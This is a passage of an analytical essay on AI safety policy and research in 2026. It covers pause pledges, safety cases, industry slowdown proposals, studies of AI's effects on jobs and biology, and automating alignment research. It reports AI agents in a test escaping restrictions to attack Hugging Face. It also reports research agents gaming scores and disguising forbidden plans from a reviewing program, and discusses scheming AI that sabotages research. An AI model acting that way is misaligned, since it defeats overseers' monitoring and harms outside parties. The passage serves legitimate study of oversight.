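Seven months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

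The change has a serious defence. If one company pauses and a less careful one builds the same model a few months later, the pause protects people only for those months and puts the less careful company ahead. A pause by the leader is more useful because nobody else can offer the same model yet. But a company with rivals close behind is also the most likely to skimp on safety, and the old pledge was meant for that situation.

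OpenAI kept its rule but, as Tegmark's bad equilibrium predicts, complained about the competitive disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

Anthropic also slowed down that autumn, even without its old pledge. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security after finding more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Mowshowitz had written in September that Anthropic was in a strong enough position to hold back its largest models for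 a while. The delay is therefore consistent with the February policy, which leaves room for Anthropic to pause while it is ahead of its competitors.

Neither company stopped selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced the delay.

### Which precautions came first

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, long before its models could do what the framework was meant to control. This was a real piece of foresight, and it meant that in August 2026 the company already had a definition of Critical and a list of what had to follow. But the precautions that would have mattered most in July came later, as the company's own accounts show:

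| Precaution | Before the July accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on dangerous models | Safeguards during development required only at the Critical level | OpenAI plans to cover training and release together |
| Internet access in training | Restrictions that agents could get past | No live internet access for frontier training |
| Monitoring | Safeguards on public products, and less complete monitoring of research | Monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools |
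| Tests of whether a model stays within its task | No decoy test based on a real break-in | Decoy tests, and a compulsory check before wider internal use |
| Written argument that training is safe | Outside researchers had proposed one in 2024 | OpenAI has begun to require one |

According to OpenAI's own retrospective tests, the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face accident. If they are correct, OpenAI had these safeguards in July but was not using them where they were needed. It had assumed that the main danger would come from customers, and had protected its research systems less well.

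Researchers elsewhere had described the general precaution before the accident that made a company adopt it, as had happened with theatre vents before 1903. In 2025 Shah and colleagues recommended treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does, much as a bank guards against its own employees. They wanted these defences in case training failed to give the model the right goals.

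By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow its releases. They are retrofits, but the company was able to add them within months. Software is cheaper to change than a nuclear plant, which is one reason learning from accidents may work better for AI than it did for reactors, provided the accidents stay small.

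### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

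For a training run, a developer's main claim might be that the agents cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer would then have to show that the barriers around the agents hold, that a monitor would detect any failure, and that somebody would stop the run in time. Each of these claims needs evidence, such as the results of a serious attempt to break out.

A capability gate lets work continue unless tests reveal a danger, whereas a developer that needs a safety case must stop until it can show that continuing is safe. Requiring a safety case suits the evidence dilemma better because it makes a lack of evidence a reason to wait, but it also faces Wildavsky's objection that nobody can prove a new technology harmless before using it. OpenAI, which partly agrees with this objection, calls safety cases something to build towards and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those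 for aviation or nuclear power, because new models behave in unexpected ways.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, similarly required an "affirmative case" about models that pursue the wrong goals.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should keep records that nobody can alter and use monitors that automatically pause a training run before it does harm. Developers should also track whether a model can detect that it is being tested. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or sells the finished model.

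### Slowing the whole industry

Safety cases would delay one training run at a time, whereas Amodei wanted to slow frontier development as a whole. His September essay linked to an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

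Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. According to Punto Informatico, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as employees at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have given evaluators less than they promised because they also want to protect trade secrets.

In his second essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build AI. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic adopted only a 14-day wait for itself. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was critically dangerous to confirming it, so a 60-day wait would have been long enough to get an answer, but a 14-day wait would not.

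OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different limit in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he wants the industry to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

OpenAI wants companies to agree on thresholds, based on perplexity and other tests, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. For the first threshold, it would ask whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. If a model gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2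 and 1/8, their geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4.

A shared measure such as perplexity would let companies check that rivals were keeping to the same limits. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, so companies would have to standardise both. It is also an indirect measure of danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting as an agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and the accidents of 2026 involved agents.

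### Laws and audits

A voluntary limit works only while companies choose to keep it, so Amodei also wants a federal law. In his November outline, he calls for risk assessments, testing, auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of frontier development.

Existing rules rely more on disclosure than on outside audits. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to hire outside auditors. A bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required annual audits. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

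Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts they will force careless companies to change. Somebody has to decide what a risk report must contain and when it is good enough, and a company that wants to satisfy the wording without reducing the risk will probably find a way. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for the California law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

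An auditor who reads only a company's own report depends on what the company chose to include, as a laboratory does when it tests only the samples a manufacturer sends. UL's engineers avoided this problem by buying appliances in shops. Evaluators inside the company can see more, but only if the company cannot choose what to show them or dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

Legislation may also lag behind the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An act that takes two or three years to pass may apply to models that are no longer in use. A law that requires a procedure, such as an audit before each major training run, should stay useful longer than one that lists particular tests.

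### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company can be trusted to delay a model when it finds a problem, nobody has to hold back the models that are ready. But this approach leaves each decision to a company that loses customers by waiting, and OpenAI had found its September pause expensive.

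Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but expected research to continue at the same pace. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Withholding a model protects people from customers who would misuse it, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were in a test.

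President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the United States slows down and China does not, a less cautious government may have the strongest models. Amodei also takes this risk seriously. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. This makes his third step harder, because he is asking China to cooperate while trying to restrict its industry. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development.

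The administration accepts some precautions. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes internal controls and outside auditors. A law is more likely once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, according to Punto Informatico, but Trump could veto it.

A slowdown also delays benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that slowing AI by a year delayed treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives. The extra year of research would save more lives than that on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 80,000, because extinction would kill 8 billion people. Someone who thinks the danger is real and that a year of research would help should therefore accept the delay even if the danger is small.

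Both assumptions are open to question. The extra year may achieve little, or a slowdown may let a more reckless developer take the lead and increase the danger. A critic can also object that an argument from such a small probability would justify delaying almost anything. The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers would use the time well and whether enough developers would slow down together.

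### Safety's share of AI research

The other way to help safety research keep up is to do more of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 per cent of the AI research articles published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. Most of these articles came out before ChatGPT, and the figure excludes companies' unpublished work, so it is a poor guide to what companies spend on safety research in 2026. Amodei says only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks.

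Calculating safety research's exact share requires deciding what to count. When OpenAI trained Astra to keep to its assigned task, it made the model both safer and more useful to customers. The share will look large if a company counts all such work as safety research, but may be tiny if it counts only work with no commercial use. The Human Genome Project avoided this problem by giving a fixed percentage of its budget to a separate programme.

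Safety research's share of the budget also doesn't measure how much time researchers have. A company with 100 safety researchers and six months between models can spend 600 person-months on each model. If it starts releasing a model every three months, it has 300, and would need to hire another 100 researchers to get back to 600. Even then, an experiment that takes four months to run would not finish before the next release. More money can buy more researchers and computers, but only a longer gap between models would leave time for that experiment.

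## Studies of AI's effects on society

Studying how AI affects people usually takes longer than testing a model. Researchers have to recruit participants, wait while they use the technology, and then analyse what happened. AI companies keep releasing models in the meantime.

### A trial of beginners in a laboratory

Biosecurity specialists worry that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. By 2025 language models were outperforming experts on written biology tests. Companies can use these tests of a model's biological knowledge in capability gates, but the tests do not measure what a beginner can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

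In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 used only the internet.

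From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and made them pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, not affecting it, or more than doubling it.

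The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent of participants grew human cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

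The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. By then, at least three models had set new records since the trial began: GPT-5 in August, Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The records are based on METR's estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about three and a half hours to about twelve. Of the three models, the participants used only GPT-5, which the researchers added for about the last 12 of the 39 sessions.

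METR mostly tests software tasks, so nobody can use its records to work out how well a model coaches beginners in a laboratory. But officials who read the paper in February wanted to know about the models on sale that month, and the paper covered only older ones. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Jobs for young workers

Economists have a similar problem with employment, although they have more data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Software development is among the most exposed.

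They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The economists report that employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier.

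Older, more experienced workers show no comparable gap, though they should have lost jobs too if demand for software or customer service had collapsed. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

The economists call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Education is one reason for caution. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrank to 9 points when the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjustment may remove the effect of something other than AI, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling, or it may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach.

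ADP's customers also differ from American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Government employment records support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Hiring there fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly fast if AI was the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then.

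### Remote work as a rival explanation

Office jobs that AI can help with are often ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on AI exposure and on remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that remote work makes juniors less attractive to hire, because a beginner at home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly.

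Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, taken separately, each predicted a fall in the share of hires going to juniors. The difference between an occupation with low exposure, such as carpentry, and one with high exposure, such as financial analysis, was about five percentage points. When they included both kinds of exposure in one calculation, the link with remote work remained, but the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

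The timing also favours their explanation. Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that remote work explained the rise in young graduates' unemployment better than AI did.

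Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to about 15. The gap also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams therefore disagree mainly because their data differ, and neither has shown that its data are more reliable on this point. Remote work may also have made it easier for firms to adopt AI, in which case it would be a mistake to attribute the whole decline to either one.

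Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to look for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added almost two percentage points to the recent graduates' rate, but they still found no significant rise.

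This finding conflicts with the payroll study less than it may seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead adds to the gap in exposed occupations but not to unemployment. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so a modest rise in their unemployment would be hard to detect. Still, the finding is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' job prospects by the summer of 2026.

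Evidence from other countries is mixed too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI declined after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. It also cites a German study that found no significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after allowing for remote work and the recession.

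### Why a baseline has to come first

Nobody can measure how a technology changes employment until enough employers use it. Suppose AI leads each firm that adopts it to hire 20 per cent fewer juniors. If firms with 5 per cent of junior jobs adopt it, total junior hiring falls by 1 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. If firms with 40 per cent of those jobs adopt it, the fall is 8 per cent. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which AI was common enough at work for researchers to detect its effects on recent graduates.

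Economists also need records from before adoption, which are impossible to collect afterwards. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, then fell about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. Someone whose data began in 2020 might blame AI for the whole fall. Because ADP had kept records since 2018, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues could see that about 13 of the 30 points only reversed the pandemic boom.

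Researchers can easily lose a baseline when the wording of a survey changes. The best-known American measure of AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for which the bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses to respond every 12 weeks for a year. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, accounting and administration.

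The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured adoption jumped from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent. A change in the survey's wording caused the jump, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth in adoption. Several early papers had mistakenly taken the old figures as evidence that firms were adopting AI slowly, even though 35 to 40 per cent of workers said in other surveys that they used it on the job.

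The Census Bureau's new question about business AI use is better, but the answers can't be compared directly with the previous two years of data. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions a Census economist who opposed the change for this reason. A survey can avoid this problem by asking one random group the old question and another the new question for a few months, which shows how to convert between them.

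Estimates of AI use depend on what is counted, even when the question is the same. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The figure was 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. The weighted figure is more useful for studying jobs.

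### Getting evidence sooner

Standing surveys and payroll series shorten the delay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) appeared on 12 August with data up to June, and Fairlie and Wu published their summer figures in September. Both teams could publish within weeks because others had been collecting the data for years. But such data seldom show what caused a change, so the argument over remote work continues.

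Researchers can also survey firms about their plans. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 per cent of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched that expectation. In the summer of 2026 Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. The managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work needed judgement. Firms can probably predict their software purchases better than their hiring, which also depends on sales, so the German answers are only an early warning of reduced hiring.

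AI developers get data the fastest because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use Claude for different work tasks, including whether they hand over a task or work on it with the model. Using this index, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users handed tasks over. But usage data cannot show whether anyone lost a job, and this index covers only one company's customers, whose conversations are classified by Claude itself. The March 2025 edition is also not directly comparable with later ones, because it left out use through other companies' software and they included it.

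A trial could start before a model's release if the developer gave researchers early access. Researchers could keep the laboratory, methods and staff ready and repeat the trial with each important model, using a new comparison group each time. This would save months of preparation, but each trial would still need eight weeks in the laboratory. A trial like Hong's that began on the day OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra would have ended a month after the model's release. Shorter trials of single steps would be easier to fit into the schedule, but would give less evidence about whether a beginner could complete the whole process.

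Staged release could provide a comparison group. If 1,000 firms want a new model, the developer could choose 500 at random to get it in January and give it to the rest in July. Any difference in hiring between the two groups that is too large to be chance would probably come from the model. Developers already limit early access for safety reasons, but they usually choose trusted customers, who differ from other customers. Even with random selection, firms in the second group could use a competitor's model while they waited, and six months is too short to see whether people who missed out on a first job become experienced workers later.

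### Who holds the data

Outsiders can check some of these studies much more thoroughly than others. Fairlie and Wu used public survey data, so any economist can repeat their work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used private payroll records from ADP, but they will share their code on request, and anyone can download results for each occupation from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. A critic can use these to check the final comparison, but cannot rebuild it from the original payrolls or test how the team filled in the job titles missing for about 30 per cent of the sample.

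ADP may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information, and it gives money to the Stanford laboratory. It also hides the names of its client firms, so the economists cannot compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. That comparison would help to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Protecting clients and employees is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes the central question harder to answer.

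To protect their trial, Hong and his colleagues also registered the main measure before it began, so that nobody could later swap it for a more striking one, and had an independent statistician assign people to groups. Their funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Each had one representative on the advisory board that approved publication, but neither controlled the design. The Human Genome Project's ELSI programme gave outside scholars a guaranteed budget, but such a budget would not give economists access to a payroll company's files or an AI developer's logs.

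Better public records would reduce this dependence. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say the ideal would be frequent data on every worker, including age and occupation. Such data could show whether young people missing from ADP's client firms had found similar jobs elsewhere. American employers already report wages to state governments for unemployment insurance, but most states do not ask for each worker's occupation. Asking for it now would provide a baseline for measuring later changes, though it could not recover the missing data from before 2026.

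## Leaving safety research to future AI systems

Nobody can go back and collect employment records from before AI spread, but people can do much technical safety research at any time before they need the results. If AI systems will soon do that research faster and more cheaply than people, having people do it today may waste effort. This is the newest argument for waiting, and it adds the prospect of a much larger workforce later to Ord's point about nearsightedness.

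### What to postpone

OpenAI made the idea a research plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They would then run it on a huge amount of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The plan allowed four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The host of the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) described the plan as building one trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

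Leike and Sutskever's plan still required people to do a lot of work before AI systems could take over the research. Their team had to find a way to train a model on tasks that people struggle to judge, and search the resulting model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes. The team also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests could detect them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both men had left, but Leike continued this line of work at Anthropic.

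MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, considered postponing almost everything except alignment. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress within a decade. A sceptic could say that aligned superintelligence would then solve our other problems for us, while a misaligned one would take over and make them irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing for advanced nanotechnology now, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. But they give four reasons why other work can't wait:

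- Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable AI too.
- Some opportunities will close. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons and the use of outer space, and these could last for decades.
- Some work takes years however clever the helpers are, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing an unsuitable leader.
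- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one in five chance of having everything, but a country that has already won has little reason to share.

These reasons apply mainly to laws and institutions, but also to some research on AI's social effects, such as collecting baseline data. Technical alignment research is different because people need it before they can trust a superintelligence. They can therefore hand this research over only to weaker systems, as Leike and Sutskever proposed.

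### A worked example

How much people gain by waiting depends on how much of the automated research they can use. In a hypothetical example, a field has 200 safety researchers and three years before AI can do their job, so they can complete 600 researcher-years by working now. A six-month window follows in which AI can do safety research but nobody has yet built a system that needs the results. During the window, AI does as much research as 10,000 people would, or 5,000 researcher-years.

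If people could use all 5,000 researcher-years of this research, their own three years of work, or 600 researcher-years, would add only 12 per cent to it. But suppose they have to check each result before relying on it, and can check research ten times as fast as they could do it. In six months, 200 people have 100 years of working time, so they could check 1,000 researcher-years of research and would have to set aside the other 4,000. Their earlier work would then add 60 per cent to the research they had checked.

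| What happens in the window | Checked research (researcher-years) |
|---|---|
| People check ten times as fast as they could do the work | 1,000 |
| AI does twice as much research | 1,000 |
| People check twenty times as fast | 2,000 |
| The window lasts three months | 500 |

Doubling the amount of automated research adds nothing in this example, because people already could not check most of it. Doubling the speed of checking adds 1,000 researcher-years. If half of the researchers could double that speed by spending the previous three years on better methods of checking, the field would give up 300 researcher-years of other work to gain 1,000.

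Nearsightedness strengthens the case for this choice. If early research on specific problems is worth only a tenth as much as later research, as Ord thought plausible, the 600 researcher-years of early work are worth only 60 later ones. Research on checking loses less value by being done early, since people can test their methods on work that AI already produces. But someone who thinks people could check automated research a hundred times as fast as they could do it will see little reason to start early, because 200 people could then check all of it.

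### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's researchers have tested automated research on problems where a computer can score the answer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving AI agents the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. If the weak model gets 60 per cent on a test and the strong one could get 80, a method that brings the strong model to 70 closes half the gap.

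Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, according to Anthropic. The AI agents closed 97 per cent in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at about $22 an hour. But The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model.

In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions,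 and they could not have the small model copy a better one.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In some runs on flattery, for example, the agents achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

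For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not improve their ideas after seeing the results, which is a large part of research, while the agents did so for up to two days. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, some of which were lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above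 zero, so the agents had little to beat.

The agents did equally well whether they started from a researcher's idea or chose their own direction, so they may not need human guidance on problems like these. But people had already chosen the faults and decided how to measure them.

One experiment came closer to what OpenAI had planned in 2023. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best result scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore help to align a stronger one, at least on the ten faults that the audit measured. Sonnet had used the same audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65 per cent score is probably too high.

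### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

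The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the software that ran them. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the data and experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions did not follow.

Most of the trouble came from poor judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, but dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring but chose its approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

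Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failings.

The agents in both studies ran on Opus 4.8, so the difference in their success probably came mainly from the tasks. Chen's agents could try a method, see a numerical result and try again, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and recognise when they did not have it. Safety research includes both kinds of work. An agent can look for training that raises a model's score on an honesty test, but somebody also has to judge whether a high score means that the model will be honest when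 it matters. The two studies support postponing some of the work that agents can do by trial and error, provided that people build good tests beforehand. They give little support for postponing the work of judging evidence, although newer models may do better at it, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

### Trusting the first automated researcher

People would have to make the first automated researcher trustworthy without its help. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this is a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence themselves, they could also align an AI about as good at research as the best human experts, and it would then do the remaining work much faster. Even if they could not align a superintelligence, they might be able to align this AI.

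Carlsmith's main worry is scheming, in which an AI secretly seeks power for itself and might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. In 2025 he thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming. If later models did scheme, people could still use them for work that they could check very strictly, but he writes that this prospect "should scare us" and that such use should be temporary at most.

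Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. But they could count only the cheating they detected, and their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about how much an agent determined to deceive them could hide.

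### Checking what it produces

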